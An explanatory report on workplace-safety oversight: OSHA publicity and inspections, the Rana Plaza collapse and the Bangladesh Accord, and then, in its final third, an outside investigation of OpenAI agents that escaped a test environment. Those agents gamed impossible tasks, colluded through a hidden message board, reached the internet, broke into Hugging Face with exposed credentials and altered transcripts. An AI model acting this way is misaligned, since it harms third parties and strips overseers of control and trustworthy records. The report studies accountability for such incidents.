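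Injuries can also go unrecorded because staff do not recognise them as harm, as in the hospitals, and some employers fail to send in their figures. In November 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general drew attention to missing employer injury data, as Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) reported. Official figures for 2024 put both fatal and non-fatal injuries at a long-time low, according to Benita Mehta (2026) in *Workplace Safety News*, but underreporting is a reason to treat them with some caution. The figure for deaths is more trustworthy, since a death is much harder to conceal than a sprained back.

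Inspection findings are harder to hide than injuries, because an inspector can see a missing guardrail whether or not anybody has reported a fall. Johnson's main result rests on violations that inspectors saw. In the draft, the result barely changed when he used only visits that OSHA had planned in advance, so a drop in complaints cannot explain it. In the mine study, inspectors' citations fell by about as much as injuries did, which would be unlikely if mines had merely stopped reporting injuries. In California, costs fell by more than a quarter, which is also hard to explain by underreporting, because hiding cuts and bruises would reduce the number of claims but save little money.

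Inspectors visit fewer than one in a hundred workplaces each year, and they may see no sign that a crew is tired or a shift is rushed. Even so, publishing inspectors' findings gives employers less incentive to cheat than ranking them by the injuries they report.

### What OSHA publishes now

OSHA stopped issuing press releases after 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The Canadian journalist Todd Humber, in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*, complained that employers everywhere were losing a chance to learn from other people's accidents. One of the last releases concerned a 24-year-old in Florida who died when an overinflated pipe plug exploded. The proposed fine was just over $16,000, so by then OSHA was publicising some cases well below the 2009 cutoff. The National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers' rights,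 said OSHA had also "all but stopped" issuing enforcement releases during Trump's first term.

After its silence in 2025, OSHA resumed issuing releases, but at a slower pace. Its list includes 39 releases about safety citations or settlements between the resumption and roughly April 2026, compared with 16 in the few weeks before the silence began. The last weeks of an administration may be unusually busy, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

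Inspections have declined too. OSHA carried out 23,531 between April and September 2025, down from 29,229 in the same months of 2024, and citations for wilful violations fell by 42%. These internal figures come from a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren and five other Democrats, as summarised by the lawyers Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller (2026). Good Jobs First, a policy research group, counted $94 million in penalties during the administration's first nine months, 47% less than in comparable periods over the previous 17 years, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In July 2025 the US Department of Labor (2025) revised its penalty guidelines to reduce the burden on small businesses. If regional offices still use a penalty cutoff to decide when to issue press releases, smaller fines will mean fewer releases.

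Not all of the administration's plans suggested weaker enforcement. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* reported that OSHA planned more targeted inspections of dangerous industries such as construction and warehousing.

OSHA has also continued to publish injury data. Shortly before the change of administration, it released detailed records of more than 890,000 injuries and illnesses at over 91,000 workplaces, and in spring 2025 it released figures for 2024. Researchers can use these files, but the mine study suggests that a database is a poor substitute for a story that workers and investors will see.

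A release can also explain a hazard in enough detail for others to check for it. *OSHA Fines Food Maker Over Steam Hazards* (Lustig 2026), a blog post from August 2026, described a citation against a Wisconsin food company. In February, a clogged vent line had let pressure build up in an industrial kettle until the lid flew open, injuring two workers, one of whom later died. OSHA responded that day. Five weeks later, another lid opened under pressure at the same company and burned three more workers, two of whom died. The account came too late to help these workers, but other plants with similar kettles could learn from it to check their vent lines.

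## Bangladesh's garment factories after the Rana Plaza collapse

In the United States, press releases about dangerous workplaces changed little where unions were weak. The five garment factories in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building outside Dhaka, had no unions. The building collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing at least 1,138 people, according to *13 Years after Rana Plaza* (2026), a statement from the International Accord, a safety programme that grew out of the disaster. Workers, managers, the building's owner, an engineer and several journalists had learned the day before that its pillars were cracked.

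### What people knew before the collapse

The Bangladeshi human rights group Odhikar interviewed survivors, officials and a journalist for its report *Broken Dreams* (2013). On the morning of 23 April, people found cracks two inches deep in three pillars, and factory officials used megaphones to send the workers out. A local engineer, Abdur Razzak, looked at the damage, called the building vulnerable and asked those responsible to bring in experts from the national engineering university and the capital's development authority. The owner, Sohel Rana, told reporters that the crack was no hazard and asked them not to publish. Jabed Mustafa of the newspaper *Jugantor* published anyway. His story appeared on the morning of 24 April. A man phoned him at 7:30 on Rana's behalf to ask why he had written it, and the building collapsed at 8:58.

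Accounts differ on how strong the official warning was. Odhikar reports that the engineer asked for a further inspection, whereas Human Rights Watch's *Whoever Raises their Head Suffers the Most* (2015) states that a government inspector ordered everyone out.

The bank and the shops on the lower floors closed at once, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Rana Plaza*, although one shopkeeper told Odhikar that he had stayed open until evening. The garment workers had less choice. One factory had taken its workers' time cards to make sure they came back. The next morning managers told workers the building was safe, and some threatened to dismiss anyone who stayed out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Day after cracks were found, Bangladesh factory collapse leaves 125-plus dead* describes an eleven-year-old girl who had asked her mother not to go in. Her mother asked where the money would come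 from, went to work, and died in the collapse.

Brad Adams of Human Rights Watch (2013) argued the day after the collapse that workers could have refused to enter if even one of the factories had been unionised. Nobody can know whether that is true. Organising was also dangerous. A year earlier, unknown killers had tortured and murdered the labour activist Aminul Islam.

The authorities had missed earlier chances to intervene. The local municipality had approved the building without taking responsibility for its structural design, and later allowed more floors. The owner also needed permission from the development authority, which told Odhikar that it had too few staff to work in that suburb. The labour ministry had 18 inspectors for about 100,000 factories in Dhaka district. They usually warned managers before a visit, and a typical fine was about $13. Firstpost reported that government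 investigators later blamed the collapse on poor materials, unsuitable ground and the weight and vibration of the factories' machinery. A factory collapse in the same suburb had already killed 73 workers in 2005.

Within a few hours on 23 April, people noticed the warning signs, reported them and had an engineer inspect them. The building still reopened because the decision lay with the owner and the factory managers, who would lose money by staying closed, and no regulator overruled them.

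### How the Accord worked

Many large foreign brands already monitored their Bangladeshi suppliers, as the economist Laura Boudreau notes in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), but each ran its own programme. Three weeks after the collapse, brands and unions drew up the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract that bound the brands to act on what inspectors found. If a union thought a brand had broken its promises, the union could take the dispute to a joint committee and then to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitration decision. Forty brands signed at first, and 220 had joined by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

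The factory owners did not sign. The brands imposed the terms on them as a condition of doing business, in five steps:

1. A chief safety inspector, who could not also work for a brand, union or factory, sent specialists to check the building's structure, wiring and fire safety.
2. The inspector had two weeks to send a report to the managers, the workers' representatives and the brands, and had to tell them immediately about any severe and imminent danger.
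3. Within six weeks, the inspector published the report with any repair plan.
4. The brands buying from the factory had to make it complete the repairs by fixed deadlines. If it closed for repairs, they had to require it to keep paying its workers for up to six months.
5. If the factory stalled, the inspector could name it publicly. The brands had to warn it and, if that failed, stop buying from it.

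The inspector answered to a steering committee with three seats for brands, three for unions and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. The brands funded the programme, each paying up to $500,000 a year. But the committee could not interfere with inspections or hold back reports without clear evidence of incompetence or wrongdoing by the inspector.

Other clauses dealt with the pressure that had sent people back into Rana Plaza. Brands had to make factories respect workers' right to refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe. Workers could also report concerns to the Accord's inspector in confidence, as in NASA's reporting system. Unlike NASA, the inspector could require repairs.

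The Accord also came close to offering factory owners a safe harbour. A factory could lose customers over a published list of defects even while it was fixing them. The signatories did not guarantee protection against this, but they agreed to encourage a protocol with the government so that suppliers who cooperated fully would not be penalised because of the publicity.

Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh because it gave unions a role and required binding arbitration. They formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target. The Alliance also required inspections and repairs, and a factory that failed to comply could lose the business of every member.

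### Inspections and repairs since 2013

By May 2014 the Accord's engineers were partway through inspecting 1,545 factories. They had published their first ten reports in Bangla and English, with photographs, so that workers could easily understand them. According to a Human Rights Watch article carried by Banglanews24, all ten factories had hazards to fix, and serious structural problems had forced some other factories to shut.

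Factories had reason to take the threat of lost orders seriously, because the Alliance, which covered between 600 and 700 factories, suspended 179 over five and a half years. Repairs were still slow. When Boudreau began visiting a sample of Alliance suppliers in January 2017, only a quarter of those she studied had completed at least 90% of the required work.

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as planned, but brands and unions have renewed the Accord three times. Since June 2020 a Bangladeshi body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, has run the inspections, training and complaints system. The brands' obligations now come under the International Accord, which also covers Pakistan. The International Accord announced in September 2026 that 300 brands had signed, more than ever before. Earlier that year IndustriALL, one of the global unions behind the agreement, said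 about 2.5 million workers in Bangladesh were covered.

In April 2026, the International Accord acknowledged that hundreds of factories had still not finished their repairs. Some may have joined recently, since the programme covered only about 1.8 million workers in Bangladesh when the Accord announced its 200th brand. The current Bangladesh agreement runs until 31 December 2026, and in April the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal. They had also decided to widen the complaints system from safety to all workplace matters, because it could not handle many of the workers' complaints. Just Style reported that the wider system would reach every covered factory from May 2026.

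On 20 September 2026, gas cylinders exploded while workers were unloading them from a van at a textile factory in Ashulia, near Dhaka. *7 killed, 13 injured in Bangladesh gas cylinder blast* (Xinhua, 2026) gave the first death toll, and *Textile factory explosion kills nine in Bangladesh* (Singsit, 2026) raised it to at least nine. An engineer checking pillars and wiring could easily miss a danger that depends on how people handle a delivery. People who work there every day can notice it more easily, but they need to be able to speak up.

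Inspections did not guarantee that workers could organize safely. In late 2013, Human Rights Watch (2014) interviewed 47 workers in 21 factories, including some that the Accord and the Alliance were inspecting. The workers said that some managers intimidated people who tried to set up unions and threatened to kill them.

### A randomised trial of safety committees

In July 2013 Bangladesh changed its labour law to require a safety committee in every factory with 50 or more workers. Each committee has equal numbers of workers and managers. It must meet at least once a quarter, assess the factory's risks, recommend improvements and investigate accidents. Factory owners resisted the requirement, which they saw as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and then did little to enforce them, and many committees existed mainly on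 paper.

The Alliance decided to press its suppliers to run proper committees, but it could not reach all of them at once. Boudreau used the delay to run an experiment, choosing 41 factories at random to go first and 43 to wait. The 84 factories employed nearly 92,000 people. Two factories dropped out of each group, leaving 80.

The Alliance trained two workers and two managers from each committee for two days, and the committee wrote an action plan. For six months, the factory had to send evidence of each required activity within two or three days, and the Alliance checked by phone, email and visits. Repeated failure to send evidence could lead towards suspension. Boudreau's team spent a full day at each factory before the programme, another about five months later, and a third nine or ten months after the first. They surveyed workers and managers and read the committee's records. On the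 later visits they also checked safety on the production floor.

The committees became more active. By the second visit, 56% of those in the programme had assessed their factory's risks, compared with 15% in the waiting group. They met about twice a quarter, up from about 1.3 times normally, and their minutes referred more often to decisions and risk assessments. Safety on the production floor improved slightly, with workers more likely to wear the right protective equipment, for example. Building repairs did not speed up, probably because they often needed large investments that a committee could not secure in a few months.

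Injury counts, like pilots' reports, are hard to interpret, because an active committee might prevent injuries while also encouraging people to report more of them. Officially recorded injuries were about a quarter higher in the programme factories, but the increase came from minor injuries and could easily be due to chance. Boudreau therefore also examined the visitor logs of factory clinics, which are not used in official injury counts. On an average day, 1.1% of the workforce visited the clinic in the waiting factories, and the rate was 15% to 16% lower in the programme factories. Both results fit a combination of safer work and franker reporting. But only 62 factories had usable clinic logs, and chance alone would produce a gap in clinic visits that large nearly one time in ten.

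The results also depended on how managers treated their workers before the trial. Boudreau scored each factory by how often its managers had held production meetings with workers, then compared the top and bottom halves. The table gives the programme's effects at the second visit in standard deviations, a unit based on how much factories usually differ.

| Outcome | All factories | Better-managed half | Worse-managed half |
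|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.22 | +0.36 | +0.08 |
| Safety conditions and awareness | +0.14 | +0.23 | +0.06 |
| Workers' job satisfaction and well-being | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.27 |

The gap between better-managed and worse-managed factories is clearly larger than chance would produce only for compliance. Still, the worse-managed factories gained little, and their workers became less satisfied. Boudreau suggests that when a committee is imposed on a factory without trust, workers may learn that their employer will not listen, though she did not have the data to test this.

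By the third visit, three or four months after the close monitoring ended, the programme factories still complied better with the law than the waiting factories, but their lead on safety had shrunk to 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The waiting factories had improved, perhaps because their managers knew they would join the programme later.

Boudreau knew of no earlier experiment that had randomly varied how much say workers had across workplaces, and her trial is the closest to a controlled test of open discussion at work. She found no evidence that the training or the action plan explained the results, and concluded that workers and managers were sharing information better. But the committees met under the threat of losing orders, so the trial cannot show what discussion achieves without that threat. Much of the extra discussion may also have come from managers,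 because worker members did not report participating more in meetings. Nobody died at any of the factories during the trial, so it cannot show whether committees prevent disasters.

Even with its power over orders, the Alliance did not always know what factories were doing. At 13 of 36 programme factories, the committee had not assessed any risks by the second visit, although the Alliance's records showed that it had. Boudreau's team found that a couple of factories had falsified the record, and that in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The threat of losing orders, like bad publicity, can encourage factories to hide problems.

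### Who held the power and who paid

Factory owners objected to foreign brands acting as their regulator. When 77 brands signed the International Accord in 2021, Bangladesh's garment manufacturers' association refused to accept it, maintaining that only the RMG Sustainability Council had approval to oversee safety, according to Fibre2Fashion's *77 brands commit to garment workers safety with International Accord*. The owners had a point about representation, because the original Accord gave suppliers places on an advisory board but none on the steering committee, even though they could lose their business over its inspectors' findings.

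Nobody in Bangladesh had made factory owners comply with safety rules. According to a workers' federation, more than a tenth of members of parliament had stakes in garment factories in 2013, and Human Rights Watch knew of no case in which the government had prosecuted an owner over workers' deaths. Foreign buyers could threaten to cut orders, and owners took that seriously. Boudreau cites a study of Gap's suppliers by Matt Amengual and Greg Distelhorst, who found that failing an audit led factories to comply better if it came with the threat of fewer orders.

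The complaint about money is harder to answer. Owners had to get the repairs done, and some passed the cost on to their workers. WSWS (2014), a socialist news site, reported that two companies sent more than 6,000 workers home without pay after the Accord's staff asked them to close for immediate repairs. The Accord told brands to prevent workers from losing pay in this way.

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, examined what happened to workers across the industry, using six rounds of Bangladesh's Labour Force Survey. Wages and conditions might have changed after 2013 even without the collapse. The economists therefore built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other industries chosen to resemble the garment industry before the reforms. They could then estimate the effect in each later period:

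effect = outcome for garment workers − weighted average outcome in the other industries

Working conditions improved. Bossavie and colleagues reported in an earlier article that women's wages rose at first but fell in the longer run, and so did the likelihood of having a formal contract. This is consistent with owners eventually recovering the cost of safety from their workers. But the government had also raised the minimum wage, and brands had become more reluctant to use small subcontractors. The study measured the combined effect of these changes, so its results don't isolate the effect of the inspections. Safety committees probably did not cause the fall in wages, since Boudreau found no detectable loss of wages, jobs or output, though the same may not be true of more expensive changes such as rebuilding a staircase.

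The Accord's supporters reply that brands had to share the cost. The Accord required brands to negotiate terms that let factories afford repairs, and allowed brands to lend money, invest or pay for the work directly. Brands also promised to maintain their orders from their main suppliers for two years, as long as the business remained viable. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists the duty to pay prices that support safe workplaces among the principles behind the 2021 agreement. Outsiders would struggle to check whether brands paid such prices, because the Accord published each factory's defects but kept secret which brands bought from it and how much they ordered.

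## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

Factory owners in Bangladesh let inspectors in because they would otherwise have lost their foreign customers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, itself invited outside investigators in July 2026. Nine days earlier, it had learned that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for developers to share.

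OpenAI is a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The models were working as *AI agents*, which take actions with software tools over many steps. Their break-in counts as an incident because it breached safety limits but caused no reported injuries.

Three outside researchers learned a great deal about how the agents behaved but much less about how OpenAI had let the incident happen, because their agreement with the company excluded most of that subject.

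### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. For such tests, OpenAI switches off some safeguards to measure everything a model can do, and relies on an isolated environment to contain the model. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the test's targets could not be solved in the way the instructions required. Agents given these targets looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave one another messages on a server that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. They pooled what they learned, reached the internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed.

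Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of the agents took part in an attack that gained administrator-level control over parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and copied four private collections of code. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

### Two months of warnings

Signs of trouble had appeared during training in May. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files it could not reach. The agent kept looking for a workaround and tried but failed to break out through the software server. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then an OpenAI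 team noticed an agent using this message board and going online without permission. OpenAI describes these events in its technical report on the incident, but its account of the sighting leaves out whom the team told.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents continued until their activity disabled the server late on 4 July.

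Responders then realised that agents had taken over the server. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and told JFrog, the company that makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Tests resumed on 7 July. By early the next day, agents had found another way out and were back on the internet.

OpenAI had repaired the server without removing the reason agents kept attacking it. Many agents still had impossible tasks and an incentive to cheat, so after OpenAI fixed one flaw, they looked for another. The board that investigated the *Columbia* disaster had criticized the same habit of fixing the immediate fault without addressing the underlying cause.

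The responders' knowledge also didn't reach the people who could have drawn a wider conclusion from it. The responders came across the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that the board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" when the tests restarted. The controllers at Reagan airport similarly struggled to get others to act on what they knew, although they had at least worked out a remedy.

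In May, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, had published a review of 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped test environments, and some tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied information for the review, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI therefore had recent evidence, from its own agents and its competitors', that an unauthorised message board might be a serious problem.

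### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. It announced a security incident on 16 July and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents that were by then attacking the company's own systems. Staff began shutting the test down about five and a half hours later. They found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored with another company. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and that its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

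This part of the incident supports the case for openness. Hugging Face had announced a recent break-in, so OpenAI's staff already knew about it when they found the credentials. The two companies compared evidence and connected their investigations the same day. In 1974, United had a similar clue to the danger at Dulles, but TWA never heard about it.

The Decoder noted in July that at least a week had passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models had carried out the attack. OpenAI later described events from 8 May, and counting from that date the gap was more than ten weeks, which made the company's record look worse.

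### Three accounts of one attack

Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside researchers each described the attack from different evidence. Hugging Face did a forensic analysis of the traces left on its own systems and counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI's report covers the longest period, from April to late July. It describes the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's response and its plans to prevent a repeat, none of which the outside researchers examined. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on what the agents had been trying to do. They could read the agents' *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

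Accounts differ on the agents' motive. The Decoder says they were trying to steal the test's answers, and OpenAI writes that they expected Hugging Face to hold datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could make cheating look legitimate. Many agents had already decided that their task was impossible.

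A developer could reduce the risk by guarding the answers better if the agents were trying to get them. If the agents were instead trying to fool the scorer, it would do more good to remove the impossible tasks and examine the training that made agents try so hard to pass.

The researchers also found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in, although their written reasoning acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Their stated reasons were that the cheating research would be useful to everyone on the board and that they should help their peers.

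The best clue to the root cause is in OpenAI's report, which says the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It had also trained the model during the weeks when an unauthorised message board and internet access were available, so the training may have rewarded the behaviour that caused trouble in July. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration might explain why agents obeyed requests on the board. The agreed scope of the investigation kept them from following this up, and OpenAI removed some details about the model's training and use from their report.

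The decisions people made at OpenAI have received less scrutiny than the agents' behaviour. The company's account of the June alarm doesn't explain why it let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and it has left its handling of such incidents in training and testing to a separate review. It brought in outside firms, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers and check its main findings. These firms may have done this well, but they were working for OpenAI.

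### What OpenAI and the researchers agreed

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
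4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement ruled out every other question, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the attack on its own systems on 19 July.

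OpenAI paid the researchers nothing, in line with METR's policy, but gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which they valued at about $400,000, to analyse the records. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not search the company's systems and had to ask OpenAI for any data they wanted.

The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it. The company had stopped all use of the model on 25 July, which was a sensible precaution but prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would behave the same way again.

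The original plan allowed only two days on site. The researchers began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen because they contained signs of the break-in. That selection could easily miss agents that had used the message board but stayed out of the attack. The researchers pointed out the weaknesses in their data, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them found by searching for any agent that had used the main message board.

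To check how complete their collection was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this, they estimated that agents in the collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The extra visits also helped the investigators correct mistakes. According to Wijk and colleagues, a name that kept appearing in the messages at first seemed to refer to a phase of some large project. They learned only on the third visit that it belonged to an agent, usually one that was directing much of the work.

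OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work and say whether the removals mattered. They stated that, apart from gaps marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their private report had a hundred or more direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish only thirty, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response.

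### Relying on AI to read the records

Three people could not have read all this themselves. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that language models process). A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, reading them once would take 65,000 hours, or more than ten years for three people working full time.

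The researchers therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and pick out passages for the researchers to read. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The researchers checked what they could but had to trust much of the agents' work without verifying it.

The investigators had doubts about the result. The agents that did the analysis made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and others probably remain. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which could make deception seem more excusable, or teamwork more impressive, than it was.

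The researchers could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. Other agents running on the same model had joined the attack, and reading about their cooperation might have encouraged GPT-5.6 Sol to protect them. The researchers noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have noticed any. Using another developer's model might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to give confidential records to a competitor.

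Agents had also altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Every alteration the researchers found was a small and obvious experiment, but more skilful alterations would have been harder to find.

Wijk and colleagues thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors, but that their team could not have done the work in the time available without the AI. Their broad findings, such as how many agents used the board, are probably more reliable than their explanation of why agents joined the attack, which depends more on interpreting long passages of reasoning.

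### How independent was the inquiry?

Wijk and colleagues called their work "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation. OpenAI brought them in during its own inquiry, showed them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and gave them more data when they asked. Their findings were unflattering to the company, showing that hundreds of its agents had knowingly attacked another business. They published on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's announcement, while the NTSB's investigation of Flight 514 took almost a year.

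One critic thought the researchers had done well with what they had, but blamed OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted a neutral body with the same access and control over its own reports as the NTSB, required by law if companies would not agree to it.

Company engineers take part in the NTSB's inquiries too, but the Board chooses the questions and writes the conclusions. At OpenAI, the researchers joined an inquiry on the company's terms. If Boeing had been able to set similar terms after the Lion Air crash, it could have confined investigators to what the software and the pilots did that day and kept them from asking why Boeing had relied on a single sensor or left MCAS out of the manuals.

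The researchers also acknowledged a pressure that an official investigator would feel less. METR needs good relations with AI companies to do its work, and harsh treatment of one company might discourage others from inviting outside investigators. They wrote that this concern had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell what a less cautious draft would have included.

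METR also has personal connections to the industry. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' rules would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. An accountant who has lived with or dated somebody at the company under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Few people outside the AI companies have the skills for this work, so some personal ties are hard to avoid, but a permanent public body could set rules about them.

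The three researchers were neither employed nor paid by OpenAI, but their inquiry was only partly independent because OpenAI decided what they could ask about and had the final say on what non-public information they could publish. Nothing suggests that OpenAI used this control to change a finding. The more serious limitation was that the researchers could not investigate some subjects at all.

### What METR had asked for

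METR published a standard for such inquiries in July, days before it began this one. It wanted developers to keep systematic records of incidents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, an investigation should establish what the agents did and then trace the causes back through their training. The August inquiry met some of these requirements.

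| What METR asked for in July | What the researchers got |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions | Answered |
| How agents reasoned, deceived and colluded | Answered, with heavy use of AI to read the records |
| Which safeguards were active | Answered in part; how well they worked was out of scope |
| Whether agents would have done something worse | Out of scope |
| How training produced the behaviour | Out of scope |
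| Whether the planned remedies would work | Out of scope |
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, some with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Not part of the inquiry |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested retraining a model without some of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but accepted that a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. The six days of investigation at OpenAI were much closer to the narrower kind.

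*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, divides the causes of incidents involving AI agents into flaws in the system itself, such as its training data, the circumstances in which the agent was working, and errors in the agent's reasoning. Investigators at OpenAI had good evidence about the circumstances, including the impossible tasks, and plenty about the reasoning. They had the least evidence about how OpenAI had built the system, which a developer would have to examine to stop the next model from behaving the same way.

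Because the investigation did not cover remedies, some of OpenAI's claims also went untested. The company states that if its current system for monitoring chains of thought had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but alarms had sounded on 27 June and 5 July, and both times testing continued or soon resumed.

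OpenAI's plans partly address this. The company is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert within a short time. On 27 June, however, somebody did respond and decided that the test could go on. OpenAI has also proposed rules on which behaviour staff must report to senior people and who may stop a test, which would have been more useful that day. The company's safety advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have been reviewing the work, so the review has been largely internal.

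### Evaluators inside the companies

Until the summer, outside evaluators had mostly tested finished models remotely. METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day agents took control of OpenAI's server. METR had tested the model over an internet connection, under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

An evaluation of that kind was unlikely to reveal what other agents were doing inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, hoped to become an embedded evaluator and so had an interest in this conclusion. But the chronology supports it, since the trouble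 began in training and most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

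Anthropic began first, and in October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Six METR staff now have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their reasoned conclusions.

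Gyges pointed out a weakness in the bank comparison before the team arrived. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Unlike Boeing's authorised representatives, METR's staff do not depend on the company they examine for their jobs, which should make it easier for them to report bad news. However, they lack a regulator's authority.

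OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations the company chose: METR; Apollo; Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies their inner workings. Each has an agreed subject.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six from Apollo to spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them or their successors. The plan covers training, testing and use within the company. The team will also examine whether someone reading a model's reasoning could detect such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating.

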